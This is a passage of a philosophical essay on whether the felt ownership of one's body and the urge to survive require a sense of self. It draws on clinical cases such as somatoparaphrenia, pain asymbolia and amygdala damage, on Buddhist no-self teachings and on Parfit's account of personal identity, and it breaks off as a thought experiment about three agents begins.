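If ownership and protection are linked, people who disown a limb should react less when something threatens it. Romano, Gandola and colleagues (2014), in *Arousal responses to noxious stimuli in somatoparaphrenia and anosognosia*, tested this by moving a needle toward each hand of 15 people with brain damage and measuring skin conductance before it arrived. Five had somatoparaphrenia, in which people disown a limb. Another five still felt that their limbs were theirs but were not fully aware that they had lost sensation. The last five were paralysed on one side but had neither problem. Only the patients with somatoparaphrenia responded less when the needle approached the affected hand than when it approached the other. The comparison groups make it unlikely that paralysis or loss of sensation alone explains the difference.

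Romano's conclusion is the opposite of de Vignemont's. In a summary for the International Association for the Study of Pain, *Sense of ownership is necessary to anticipate pain*, he suggests that people need to feel that a body part is theirs before they can react properly to a threat approaching it. De Vignemont takes the weak reaction to show that the limb is no longer on the protective map, which is why it no longer feels like the patient's own. The results fit both views, and also a third, that the brain damage affected ownership and anticipation separately. A study of five patients is unlikely to include one who lost only one of the two.

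Romano, Sedda and colleagues (2015), in *Body ownership*, studied ten people who wanted a healthy limb amputated because it didn't feel like part of them. Unlike people with somatoparaphrenia, they knew the limb was theirs. Both groups reacted less when a painful stimulus approached the unwanted limb without touching it, which suggests that feeling the limb is one's own matters more here than believing it is. But when the stimulus touched the limb, the people who wanted an amputation reacted more strongly than when it touched a limb they accepted.

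That second result is hard to reconcile with any simple link between ownership and protection. De Vignemont distinguishes responses to pain that aim to protect the body, such as taking weight off a sprained ankle, from those that aim to get rid of the pain, such as taking a painkiller. This may help explain the result, since a person could want a pain to stop without caring about the limb it was in. The skin responses don't show whether this happened, because they measure arousal, not what people wanted.

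### Feeling pain without guarding against it

People with pain asymbolia say they are in pain, often intense pain, but it doesn't distress them. They can judge where a painful stimulus is and how strong. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (Gerrans, 2024) discusses six patients who did not withdraw from painful stimuli anywhere on the body or react to threatening gestures. Five also ignored verbal threats. The patients seemed unable to learn how to protect themselves. Schilder and Stengel had earlier described a woman who let an investigator prick her, pinch her and strike her with hard objects. She never pulled her arm back with any force or tried to get away.

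The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that people with asymbolia feel pain but aren't bothered by it, and so don't protect themselves. The philosopher Colin Klein objected that people can protect themselves from pain that doesn't distress them. Surgeons have sometimes treated chronic pain by lobotomy, which disconnects circuits involved in distress from the front of the brain. Patients said afterwards that the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them, yet their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were normal or exaggerated. So a lack of distress doesn't explain why people with asymbolia barely flinch.

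Klein proposed that asymbolia is a kind of depersonalization, in which people feel detached from their own bodies or experiences. One person with depersonalization said that pain in her body felt like somebody else's. On Klein's reading, people with asymbolia fail to protect themselves because the pain no longer seems to concern them.

Gerrans finds an anatomical difficulty for both readings. Distress depends on the anterior insula, which is underactive in depersonalization according to the leading accounts. But asymbolia follows damage to the *posterior* insula. Gerrans suggests that the brain regulates the body using a self-model with several levels. The posterior insula combines basic signals about the body's condition, and the anterior insula relates them to their significance for the person. Asymbolia and depersonalization would then be failures at different levels of the same self-model.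 In an earlier paper, *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience. An Interoceptive Active Inference Account* (2020), he says that patients with asymbolia experience the pain as happening to their body, but not as theirs.

Grahek holds that the patients stop protecting themselves because they lose the sense of urgency, while Klein and Gerrans hold that they first lose the sense that the pain is theirs. The lobotomy cases favour Klein's view about flinching. They are weaker evidence about planned precautions, because lobotomy patients were also untroubled by the prospect of further pain. Distress may still motivate such precautions.

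Asymbolia also creates a problem for de Vignemont if Gerrans is right that the patients still experience the body as their own, because they don't protect it. She could reply that the body is still on the protective map, but the map no longer controls action. That would preserve the first half of her hypothesis, about which body parts feel owned. It supports the second half less well, on which ownership *is* a feeling of the body's value, since these patients show little sign of valuing their bodies. Bermúdez had already judged the first half more promising. He thinks de Vignemont should drop the special feeling and explain how people experience the body as something to be protected.

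### Panic in people who do not fear snakes

A woman known as SM lost most of her amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain, to a rare disease. She had felt no terror since her teens. Snakes, spiders, horror films and haunted houses did not frighten her, and neither did a man who held her up at knifepoint. If she still felt that her body was her own, her case is another difficulty for the view that feeling that a body is one's own consists in feeling its value, though she might have valued her body without fearing for it.

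In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) asked SM and two other women with similar damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to rip off their masks. They said afterwards that the experience was completely new to them. Only three of 12 healthy participants panicked. Many of the healthy participants began to sweat before inhaling the gas, but the patients showed no fear in advance.

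Three patients are too few to show that amygdala damage makes panic *more* likely. Six of the 15 participants panicked, including all three patients, and a random selection of six would include all three about 4 per cent of the time. But one case is enough to show that someone without a working amygdala can panic. An article in The Psychologist discusses whether the patients really felt what other people call fear, and includes the reply that SM talks about fear appropriately and recognises it in others.

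Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, retested two of the patients, who are identical twins. This time the researchers injected isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race and can cause breathlessness. Both twins became anxious but only one had a panic attack, compared with four of 15 healthy women. The twin who panicked rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10, and her sister rated hers 0. Salt water injections had no effect on either. Evidence from two people is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the panic came from what they felt inside their bodies.

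The amygdala cases show that people can lose most of their fear of things outside the body and still feel alarm at what is happening inside it, so these two sources of urgency are separable. The cases don't show that urgency can exist without a sense of self, because nothing suggests that these women had lost the sense of being one bounded person.

### Consequences for the urgency claim

Refuting the urgency claim would require a case of someone who fears for their survival but lacks the sense of being a bounded self. The table lists what each condition changes.

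| Condition | Body representation | Ownership | Urgency or arousal | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-hand illusion | Takes in a false hand | Extends to the false hand | Rises when the false hand is threatened | Possible urge to withdraw |
| Somatoparaphrenia | Some patients can still locate the limb | Missing for one limb | Reduced as harm approaches that limb | Not tested by the skin responses |
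| Desire to amputate a healthy limb | Sensation normal | Weak for one limb | Reduced before contact, increased on contact | Not tested by the skin responses |
| Pain asymbolia | Can locate pain | Disputed | Missing | Mostly missing |
| Lobotomy for chronic pain | Can still feel pain | No known loss | Greatly reduced | Reflexes normal or exaggerated |
| Amygdala damage | No known loss | No known loss | Little fear of outside threats, but panic when suffocating | Tried to remove the mask |

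None of these people meets the test. Someone who disowns an arm still feels like a bounded person, with the boundary in a different place. Romano's patients also reacted normally when the needle approached the other hand. People with asymbolia lack the urgency, so they can't show that it occurs without a self. They support the urgency claim only if Klein or Gerrans is right about why they lack it. Akinetic mutism has the same limitation, because the concern disappears there too.

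The bodyguard hypothesis poses a different problem for the urgency claim. If feeling that a body is one's own is the same as feeling that it matters, the sense of ownership would not explain concern for the body. The urgency claim might still be true of that concern.

Suffocation is harder to fit into this scheme. De Vignemont herself argues that feelings from deep inside the body can't contribute much to the sense of ownership, because they carry no information about where the body ends. Yet such feelings made SM panic, although a knife had not frightened her. This suggests that the most intense kind of urgency doesn't depend on the system that marks the body's edge, and agrees with Damasio's later view that homeostatic feelings come before the self. A defender of the urgency claim can answer that SM still felt that *she* was suffocating, and that she needed some representation of her own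 face to tear at the mask. A better test would be to give carbon dioxide to someone who had temporarily lost the sense of being a separate subject, as some people report in ego dissolution, and to ask afterwards whether anyone had seemed to be in danger.

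## Buddhist accounts of the bounded self and the craving to exist

Buddhist texts describe people, called arahants, who have permanently lost the sense of being a separate self. They no longer fear death or long to live, yet they go on eating and looking after their bodies. If arahants exist, people can stay alive without feeling like bounded selves, though wanting to stay alive may still require that feeling. The same texts describe people at an earlier stage, who no longer believe in a self but still have a desire to be. Their case is relevant to the belief claim, which holds that special concern for one's own future requires believing in a self that persists.

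### What no-self denies and what it leaves

The early discourses of the Pali Canon record teachings attributed to the Buddha, who lived in northern India about 2,500 years ago. They divide a person into five groups of processes, called the aggregates: the body; feeling, meaning here only the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral tone of an experience; perception, which recognises things; mental formations, such as intentions and emotions; and consciousness.

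According to Struhl, the Buddha has two arguments that none of the five aggregates is a self. A self would have to be permanent, but all five keep changing. A self would also have to be in control, but people can't simply decide how their bodies or minds will be. In the discourse on the not-self characteristic, the Buddha argues that if the body were a self, one could tell it how to be, and it would not cause suffering.

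The argument from control works only against a self with complete control. A driver controls her car even though she can't stop it rusting. Both arguments also leave open that a self exists outside the aggregates. Struhl explains that Buddhists respond by claiming that the five aggregates include everything in a person. Each state causes later ones, so nothing else is needed to hold a life together. He accepts that this makes a separate self unnecessary but doesn't prove that there isn't one.

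The Buddha argues against ownership, and his argument doesn't count against the body, the regulation that keeps it alive, or Damasio's body maps. *Insight Knowledge of No Self in Buddhism* (Albahari, 2014) quotes a discourse in which the Buddha asks some monks to imagine people carrying off or burning the grass and branches of the grove they are in. Would the monks think that these people were carrying off or burning *them*? They say no, because the grove is neither their self nor anything that belongs to it. He tells them to regard their bodies, feelings and thoughts in the same way. The discourses call the opposite habits, regarding these things as one's self or as belonging to it, "I"-making and "mine"-making.

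### Craving for existence

The Buddha taught that suffering comes from craving, and he distinguished three kinds: craving for sensual pleasure, for continued existence and for non-existence. Someone who craves non-existence is still preoccupied with what will become of her, so losing the wish to live is not enough to free a person from craving.

Craving is narrower than the "urge" that Damasio finds in every living thing. In the Buddha's account of how suffering arises, contact with an object leads to feeling, feeling leads to craving, and craving leads to clinging. Albahari stresses the distinction between feeling and craving. The unpleasantness of hunger is a feeling, while craving is the emotional investment in things being different. Buddhist training aims to stop feeling from producing craving.

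According to the urgency claim, felt urgency about one's survival requires a sense of being a bounded self. "Urgency" here could mean either the unpleasantness of hunger or the craving that usually follows it. Damasio's later view that feelings come before the self is about the unpleasantness, so Buddhists can accept it and still hold that craving requires a sense of self.

Buddhist accounts differ over whether the mistake about the self or the craving comes first. Garfield (2020) says in *What Does No-Self Really Mean?* that attraction and aversion rest on a primal confusion about reality. The Buddha's full causal sequence begins with ignorance, but one of the four kinds of clinging that arise from craving is clinging to a doctrine of self. So some confusion comes before craving, while explicit theories of the self come after it, perhaps because people who want to go on existing welcome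 a theory that they will. Struhl makes a related suggestion, using Freud's idea that an illusion is a belief people hold because it fulfils a wish.

### The monk who still thought "I am"

Access to Insight's *Khemaka Sutta* opens with a monk named Khemaka severely ill and in pain. Some elder monks send a messenger to ask how he is, and then whether he regards any of the five aggregates as a self. When he says he does not, they conclude that he must be an arahant. He says he isn't, because the sense "I am" has not left him. When they ask what this "I" is, he walks over to them to explain.

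A conceit, a desire and an underlying tendency linger in Khemaka, all with the content "I am", but he does not mean that his body, his consciousness or something apart from them is "I". "Conceit" here means the habit of taking oneself as the reference point more than it means vanity. In the translation in Reading Faithfully's *SN 22.89 Khemakasutta*, he compares the sense "I am" to a flower's scent, which belongs to the flower as a whole. He also compares himself to a cloth that a laundryman has washed clean but that still smells of cleaning salts or cow dung.

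In *Khemaka Sutta*, Tan explains that a trainee such as Khemaka has stopped identifying any aggregate as a self, but only an arahant has lost the notions of "I" and "mine" altogether. The traditional list of ten fetters, the mental ties a Buddhist breaks on the way to freedom, follows the same order. The view that one is a self ends at the first stage of awakening, while conceit and the desire for existence in realms beyond the senses end only at the last.

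According to this tradition, people can stop believing in a self long before they stop wanting to exist. That contradicts the belief claim if "believing" means holding a view. Khemaka's "I am" could itself count as a kind of belief, but it doesn't look like belief in a persisting owner, since there is nothing he takes himself to be. The discourse is a teaching rather than a case report, and Khemaka never says that he is afraid of dying. It is therefore better evidence that early Buddhists thought the distinction important than of how any particular monk felt.

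### Learned views and an innate sense of self

In another early discourse, the Buddha says that a newborn baby has no notion of a self and so can't hold a view about one, but already has the underlying tendency towards such a view. Later philosophers developed this into a distinction between learned and innate views of self. Vasubandhu, who wrote in the fourth or fifth century, reports an older opinion that the innate view occurs even in birds and wild animals. According to this opinion, the innate view is morally neutral, but the view people acquire by theorising is unwholesome.

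Candrakīrti, in the seventh century, similarly argued that animals have never conceived of an eternal self but evidently have a sense of "I". He therefore ridiculed the idea that refuting an eternal self would cure anyone of self-grasping. He compared this to finding a snake in the wall of one's house and calming down after checking that there was no elephant.

The philosopher Jay Garfield thinks that nearly everyone has the innate error. In *Losing Yourself* (2024), an excerpt published by the Barre Center for Buddhist Studies, he asks readers to imagine having somebody else's body and then somebody else's mind. A reader who wants another person's mind wants to be *herself* with that mind, so she must take herself to be something that has a mind and could exchange it. This is suggestive, but people can imagine things that they don't believe possible. *Losing Ourselves*, a review in Notre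 Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Garfield begins by attacking a soul-like core and later attacks modern accounts of the self that involve no such core. If the innate sense of self is only a sense of having a point of view, arguments against a soul don't show that this sense is mistaken.

Buddhist schools also disagree about what people mistake for a self.

| School | What people mistake for a self | What is left when the mistake goes |
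|---|---|---|
| Theravāda | The aggregates, or a supposed owner of them | The changing aggregates |
| Yogācāra | A continuous, mostly unnoticed stream of mind called the store consciousness | A transformed stream of mind, with no division into self and other |
| Madhyamaka | The everyday "I", when people take it to exist in its own right | The everyday person, who exists by convention, as a chariot does |

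The Yogācāra account separates staying alive from having a sense of self. Asaṅga, one of the school's founders, held that the store consciousness takes hold of the body and keeps its senses from perishing for as long as life lasts. A different mental process observes the store consciousness and mistakes it for a self. This mistake comes with a view of self, confusion about it, pride in it and love for it. Self-love therefore arises from misunderstanding a process that already keeps the body alive. Damasio's protoself and core self come in a similar order, but unlike a body map, the store consciousness also carries the effects of actions from one life to the next.

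### Illusion or delusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has checked the lines still sees a difference, just as she still sees the edges of the Kanizsa square, but she no longer acts as if the lines differed. People who have argued themselves out of believing in a self, however, mostly go on acting as before, so it is tempting to call the self a delusion rather than an illusion.

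In her 2006 book, Albahari rejected the word "delusion" because it implies that something has gone wrong with a person's thinking, whereas nearly everyone has the sense of self. Her 2014 paper gives delusion a larger role. She imagines a philosopher, Mary Analogue, who knows every fact about no-self and is about to lecture on it, but is terrified of public speaking. In Albahari's terms, Mary has a *reflective* belief that there is no self and an *action-based* belief that she is a self. The action-based belief is the delusion, and it anchors the illusion of self, so an arahant who gives up the delusion also loses the illusion.

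Panaïoti (2021), in *Illusion or Delusion?*, argues that Buddhists diagnose only a delusion. He takes delusions to be emotionally charged stories that people tell about themselves, which resist evidence and usually do harm, and he thinks a delusion can be normal if nearly everyone has it. This account fits the pride and dread that Buddhists associate with the self. It fits the innate sense of self less well, because birds and newborn babies presumably don't tell stories about themselves, and Khemaka's residual "I am" doesn't seem to be a story either. "Delusion" therefore suits the learned view and the emotions around it, while the innate sense is closer to an illusion that also affects behaviour.

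The idea of action-based belief makes the belief claim hard to test. If Mary's fear is enough to show that she believes in a self, nobody could keep the fear without the belief, and the claim would be true by definition. A fair test needs some sign of the belief other than the fear.

### How craving might draw the boundary

Albahari's *Analytical Buddhism* (2006) gives the fullest modern account of how craving could produce the sense of a bounded self. She describes the self that people take themselves to be as a bounded, persisting owner and agent that seeks happiness and avoids suffering. In her theory, the appearance of such a self has two sources, or tiers. One is awareness, which she thinks is real and unified. The other is a stream of desire-driven thoughts and emotions, which makes awareness seem to belong to someone in particular. She compares awareness to diffuse light and the boundary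 to a cloud of dust that gives the light a shape.

Many scholars read Buddhism as denying unified awareness as well, leaving only a bundle of passing mental events. Her account of the boundary doesn't depend on whether they are right.

Albahari's argument starts with emotions such as nervousness before a speech. To be nervous, a speaker has to see herself as the person who will give the speech and imagine a gap between herself and the outcome she wants. The emotion therefore represents a self on one side and success or failure on the other. Albahari suggests that repeated thoughts of this kind create this boundary, even though it seems to exist before them.

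People also feel like themselves when they aren't emotional, which she explains by treating craving as a standing disposition. Someone shifting in a chair hardly notices the movement, but would have become annoyed if they couldn't move. The possibility of their own discomfort was already guiding them. A mind that constantly monitors its own interests will come to see even a blade of grass it cares nothing about as something other than itself.

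If the nervous woman's emotion is about *her* success, it already includes some representation of her, so it can't be what first creates one. Albahari accepts that craving and the sense of a boundary depend on each other. The example of the hen that sees corn without thinking about herself suggests how the process could begin. An animal's desires may at first be only for corn or for an end to pain, and may serve one body because they can move only that body. They would begin to represent the animal only when it had to imagine its own future.

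Albahari uses Damasio's patients at two points. She first needs to show that awareness can occur without a sense of being bounded, since otherwise the boundary might be part of awareness itself. She rejects people with depersonalization as examples because they are often terrified by their condition, and she thinks nobody could be so distressed without feeling that it was happening to *them*. She says the same about people with Cotard's syndrome, who believe that they are dead or don't exist. She quotes an analysis of 100 cases in which 89 per cent had depression and 65 per cent had anxiety. She settles on epileptic automatisms, in which Damasio's patients are awake but show no emotion.

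Albahari later uses the same patients as evidence that emotion produces the sense of self, because they lose both together. But she inferred the loss of self partly from the lack of emotion, so the two losses were bound to coincide. Her treatment of depersonalization creates a similar problem for the urgency claim. A terrified person who reports having no self could refute the claim, but Albahari counts the terror as proof that a self remains. She may be right about particular patients, but treating every such case this way would make the claim impossible to refute.

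The memories that Damasio's patient L had of recovering suggest that she regained some sense of self before she regained any concern. If so, she is a counterexample to Albahari's view that the sense of self needs craving.

| | Damasio | Albahari |
|---|---|---|
| Where the explanation starts | Regulation of the body | Awareness and craving |
| How the boundary arises | The brain represents the organism it regulates | Desire-driven thoughts represent someone whose interests are at stake |
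| What the sense of self does | Makes the organism's concern for itself more effective | Sustains craving, which in turn sustains it |
| Can a person live well without it? | No, in a complex environment | Possibly, after long training |

The two accounts are closer than they appear in the table. Albahari draws on Damasio's theory for her own, and both give desire and emotion a central place. They disagree about whether survival requires a sense of self. Damasio concluded from his patients that people who lose the sense of self can't look after themselves. Albahari replies that all these patients had some disturbance of the brain, which may have caused the helplessness directly. She suggests that in people who lose the self through meditation, steady attention to their surroundings might protect them in place of self-concern. This is speculation, but a patient in an automatism and an alert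 meditator do differ in this kind of attention.

Vuković (2025), in *Damasijev pojam jastva i budistički pojam anatta*, compares Damasio's account of the self with the Buddhist teaching of no-self (*anattā*). Both describe a self that keeps changing and depends on conditions. Damasio considers it a useful biological construction, whereas Buddhists consider it a harmful delusion to overcome. Vuković asks whether the self that helps an organism survive might also keep it suffering. That is quite possible, since natural selection favours what helps animals survive and reproduce, whether or not it makes them content, so Damasio and the Buddhists could both be right about the same sense of self.

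### Why an arahant eats

In verses attributed to the Buddha's disciple Sāriputta, the speaker longs neither for death nor for life, but awaits his time as a worker awaits his wages. Albahari explains that arahants still have unpleasant bodily feelings such as pain, and lose only the mental suffering that craving adds. In a well-known discourse, an ordinary person in pain is like someone hit by two arrows, first the bodily pain and then the distress about it, while a trained disciple is hit only by the first.

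The simplest explanation of the eating is that the body keeps regulating itself. Hunger still arises, and responding to it out of habit may not require craving. The reflexes of lobotomy patients show that protective reactions can persist after distress is gone. But reflexes don't explain why a monk takes his bowl to the village each morning, before he is desperate for food.

The early texts explain this by purpose. Monks are to reflect that they eat to sustain the body and support the religious life, not for amusement or good looks. They are also to avoid wild elephants, snakes, thorns and cliffs. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, a later Buddhist dialogue, the king asks the monk Nāgasena why monks care for their bodies if they don't hold them dear. Nāgasena compares this care to treating a battle wound. The king agrees that he put ointment and a bandage on his own wounds only to let the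 flesh heal, not because he loved them. The king also asks why an arahant in pain doesn't simply die, and Nāgasena answers that the wise don't shake down unripe fruit but wait for it to ripen.

In the account of his last months, the Buddha falls gravely ill and holds the illness back because he thinks it would not be right to die before speaking to his followers. An arahant with a similar reason to stay alive could plan ahead and avoid danger without valuing survival for its own sake.

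An arahant would still need to know which mouth to put food into. Albahari distinguishes perspectival from personal ownership, and describes the arahant as acting fluently from an embodied point of view without identifying with it. In one early discourse, the Buddha says that an arahant may say "I speak" and "they speak to me", using the words only as ordinary expressions. An arahant could therefore have what Millikan calls an active name for oneself, or could do without one if the hungry body and the moving hand are already connected. The case doesn't refute the planning claim, that foresighted self-preservation requires a self-representation, because an arahant loses the feeling of being a bounded owner but not necessarily every representation of the person.

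Struhl doubts that anyone could live without the felt sense of self all the time. The Buddha organised a monastic order and told stories about his own past, and Struhl thinks that planning and remembering on this scale need that sense. He suggests that even the enlightened alternate between having it and recognising it as an illusion. He makes a good case that they must represent themselves as one person among others, with a past and a future. It is less clear that this representation has to feel like an owner whose survival matters above other things, since a biographer can follow one person through many years without feeling that she is that person.

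All this assumes that arahants exist. Albahari quotes a Buddhist friend who said that "perhaps one or two" do. Researchers have studied experienced meditators but have not been able to confirm that any of them was an arahant. A confirmed arahant would not refute the urgency claim, because the craving to live and the sense of self would have disappeared together, as the claim predicts. However, the case would count against Damasio's view that people need the sense of self to survive.

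### Śāntideva on the hand and the foot

The Indian monk Śāntideva, who wrote in the eighth century and belonged to the Madhyamaka school, asked what *reason* anyone has to protect herself more than others. His argument, in verses 90 to 103 of the eighth chapter of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, takes the form of a debate with an egoist:

1. Other people dislike fear and pain just as I do, so what is special about me, that I protect only myself?
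2. The egoist replies that other people's pain doesn't hurt him.
3. His own future pain doesn't hurt him now either, yet he guards against it.
4. He says that it will be *he* who suffers it. Śāntideva answers that this is a false idea, since one person dies and another is born.
5. He says that whoever has a pain should deal with it. But the pain in a foot is not the hand's, and the hand protects the foot.
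6. He admits that this may be unreasonable but says it comes from the sense of "I". Then he should give up what is unreasonable as far as he can.
7. A series of mental states is like a queue, and a collection of parts is like an army. Neither is a real thing over and above its members, so no one owns the pain.
8. Pain should therefore be prevented because it is pain, whoever's it seems to be. Either all of it should be prevented or none.

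The third step has force even for people who believe in a self. If a pain matters to me only when I feel it, tomorrow's toothache doesn't matter today. To explain why it does matter, the egoist needs some relation between himself and tomorrow's sufferer, and in the fourth step Śāntideva denies that this relation is identity. His example is rebirth, where many readers will agree that the later person is someone else. The example is less persuasive about tomorrow, although Buddhists also hold that body and mind change from moment to moment. A queue is nothing more than the people in it, but being in the queue is still different from being across the street. Similarly, the egoist could give up strict identity and still say that tomorrow's person will have grown out of him in a way that no stranger has.

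In *Altruism and Reality* (1998), the scholar of Buddhism Paul Williams objects to Śāntideva's example of the hand that helps the foot. A person uses her hand to help her foot because both are hers. If Śāntideva denies that this person exists, he loses the ordinary explanation of why the hand moves. One can reply that the explanation needs only a body, since nerves carry signals from the injured foot to a brain that controls the hand, and no one has to own either limb. This reply explains the movement without an owner, but it weakens the comparison with helping strangers, because no nerves connect my hand to a stranger's foot.

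Williams's main objection is a dilemma. If Śāntideva denies that persons exist even in the everyday sense, there is nobody to suffer and nobody to help, and Williams thinks that a pain without a subject makes no sense. If he denies only an ultimate self, everyday persons remain, and the egoist can prefer his own everyday pain to other people's. Mark Siderits, who has defended the argument, answers that everyday persons are a useful convention. We teach children to care about their futures because each person is usually in the best position to prevent her own later pain. The ultimate reason for caring is that pain is bad, which doesn't depend on there being persons. On this reply, people may still look after themselves first, as a division of labour, but not because their own pain matters more. This defence is awkward for Śāntideva because his school, Madhyamaka, holds that pains don't exist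 in their own right either.

Stephen Harris, in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (2011), also argues that the absence of a self doesn't commit anyone to caring equally about everybody. The last step of Śāntideva's argument is that nobody disputes that pain should be prevented. But the egoist has agreed only that *his* pain should be prevented, and if he learns that no pain is his, he may conclude that none of it matters. Śāntideva could reply that pain is plainly bad to anyone who feels it, whatever they believe about selves. That is plausible, but it is a further claim that doesn't follow from no-self. The verses may not be meant as a proof, since Śāntideva introduces them as a meditation for people already training to help others.

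Śāntideva's question about justification is also separate from the question of what self-protection requires. Even if he is right that people have no good reason to guard their own futures more than a stranger's, they might still do so, just as the hand still goes to the foot. In the sixth step, he and the egoist agree that this habit comes from the sense of "I", not from an argument people have accepted. A few verses later, he says that people learned to regard their own bodies as "I" through habit, and that with practice they could regard other people's bodies the same way. If so, someone could extend her protection to others without first settling whether she has a self.

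## Parfit on personal identity and concern for one's own future

Śāntideva's egoist guards against tomorrow's pain because he thinks he will be the one to feel it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that people have reason to care about their psychological links with someone in the future, rather than about being the same person as that someone. These links normally come with being the same person but could exist without it. If Parfit is right, people who stop believing in a deep, persisting self still have something to protect, though it may differ from what they thought they were protecting.

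### What a person's existence consists in

Parfit thinks most people believe that their continued existence is a deep fact, separate from the facts about their brains, bodies and experiences, and that it is all or nothing. A woman who hears that someone will be in pain tomorrow assumes that either she will feel the pain or she won't. A soul such as Descartes described could make that true. Reductionists about persons hold instead that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events, which one could describe without mentioning a self.

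Parfit compares persons to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, the question has no answer, even if we know everything that happened. He calls such questions empty, and thinks questions about personal identity can be empty too.

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells, making him increasingly like Greta Garbo. He survives if they replace none, but if they replace them all, the result is a copy of Garbo. If identity were all or nothing, there would be a point in this range where replacing a few more cells ended one person's existence and began another's. That is hard to believe, and nobody could ever find the point. Someone who believes in souls can still insist that it exists. Parfit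 allows that there might have been souls, and that good evidence of reincarnation would have supported belief in them, but he thinks the actual evidence is against them.

Reductionists deny only that the body and mind have a separate owner. They can still accept that persons exist, just as statues exist even though a statue consists in a lump of bronze.

Relation R is Parfit's name for the links that matter, and it combines psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a desire. It comes in degrees, and counts as strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may have few direct links with herself at twenty, but she is continuous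 with her younger self because each day was strongly connected to the one before. Relation R must also have the right kind of cause. The normal cause includes the survival of the brain, but Parfit argues that any cause counts as the right kind.

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, had objected to a similar theory of Locke's. He argued that memory can't explain identity because it presupposes it, since people remember only their own experiences. Parfit answers with an imaginary case in which surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane then seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, where she has never been. Her apparent memory is accurate, but the experience that caused it was Paul's. She may even seem to remember seeing the lightning herself. If such "quasi-memories" are possible, one can define Relation R without first assuming that the same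 person is present throughout.

### Teletransportation and the branch line

Parfit imagines stepping into a booth on Earth, where a scanner records the exact state of all his cells and destroys his brain and body. The information travels to Mars by radio, and a machine there builds an exact copy of him out of new matter. The copy, which he calls his Replica, seems to remember his whole life and even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

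Some people think that teletransportation is a way of travelling, and others that it is a way of dying. If they are reductionists, they agree that no part of the body makes the journey and that the Replica is fully R-related to the man in the booth. They disagree only about whether to call the Replica the same person, and Parfit doesn't think this choice of words should decide whether to press the button. The remaining difference from an ordinary journey is that Relation R has an unusual cause. He compares this to artificial eyes, which would be as good as normal eyes if they gave blind people exactly the same experiences. In the corrected edition of the book, Parfit says that destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival.

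A reductionist can still resist this conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that he was essentially his brain, and that a Replica's survival would not be as good as his own. Parfit replies that the brain matters only because it carries Relation R, so it no longer matters once something else can carry that relation. He allows a mild preference for keeping one's own brain, like the wish to keep one's original wedding ring instead of an exact duplicate.

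In the branch-line case, Parfit imagines that a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart. He will die within days, while his Replica on Mars will live for another forty years. The two men can talk over an intercom, and when one pinches himself the other feels nothing, so they seem clearly to be different people. Parfit denies that the man on Earth therefore faces something nearly as bad as ordinary death, which would follow if identity were what matters. The Replica is R-related to the man as he was when he pressed the button, so only his thoughts and experiences since then will have no successor.

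Parfit compares the death of the man on the branch line to taking a sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for an hour but makes him forget the second half of it by morning. To pass on a decision made in that half-hour, he must write himself a letter, and Parfit once found such a letter under his razor. The comparison shows that losing a short stretch of memory is nothing like dying. But someone who takes the pill wakes up with the same brain, while the man on the branch line never wakes up, so Nagel could accept the point about the pill and still dread the scanner. Parfit admits that this is one of the cases in which his view is hardest to believe.

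### One person becomes two

The argument from division doesn't depend on copying. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A man would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into the body of his identical brother.
2. People have survived with only one working hemisphere of the brain.
3. So the man would survive if surgeons moved half of his brain into his brother's body and destroyed the other half.
4. Suppose that he has two brothers, and surgeons successfully move one half into each. His relation to each of the resulting people is just what it was to the single survivor in step 3.
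5. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing could make him one and not the other. The best description is that he is neither.
6. But his relation to each still contains everything that survival required in step 3. So he can lose his identity without losing what matters.

In Parfit's formula PI = R + U, personal identity (PI) is Relation R plus uniqueness (U), meaning that R holds with only one future person. Uniqueness can depend on what happens in another room. Suppose surgeons plan to transplant each half of a patient's brain into a different body. If someone drops one half on a concrete floor, the patient survives as the man who receives the other half. If both transplants succeed, he doesn't. Parfit finds it implausible that anything so important to the patient could depend on whether a second transplant succeeds. He accepts that uniqueness makes some practical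 difference. Two resulting people might both want to write the same book, or one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, fulfilling two of the patient's ambitions.

David Lewis proposed avoiding the conclusion by saying that two people shared the body even before the operation, so neither loses his identity when the surgeons separate them. Parfit thinks this distorts the concept of a person too much. It also oddly implies that no one can tell how many people are now using their own body without knowing what surgeons will do later.

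The operation will probably remain impossible. Surgeons have disconnected people's hemispheres, which Parfit believes produced two streams of consciousness, but he doubts that anyone could divide the lower brain without damaging it. Damasio thinks that many of the structures that map the body, and so make a self possible, lie in the brainstem. If he is right, the self depends on a part of the brain that surgeons can't divide. Parfit calls this obstacle merely technical, which is reasonable when the question is what we should care about, but the obstacle makes the case poor evidence about how real brains produce a self.

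Damasio's principle of one body and one self still holds in the thought experiment. After the operation, each person has one body and would throw it out of the way of a car. Damasio and Parfit disagree about what the body contributes. Damasio uses its constancy to explain why the self seems to stay the same, while Parfit considers physical continuity the least important element in a person's continued existence.

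### Three agents with different things to protect

Suppose there are three agents. The first protects its present body, including its brain. The second protects Relation R with any cause. The third protects strict identity, and cares only whether some future person will be numerically the same as itself. The table shows what each would do if it planned consistently, assuming that neither person resulting from a division is the original.

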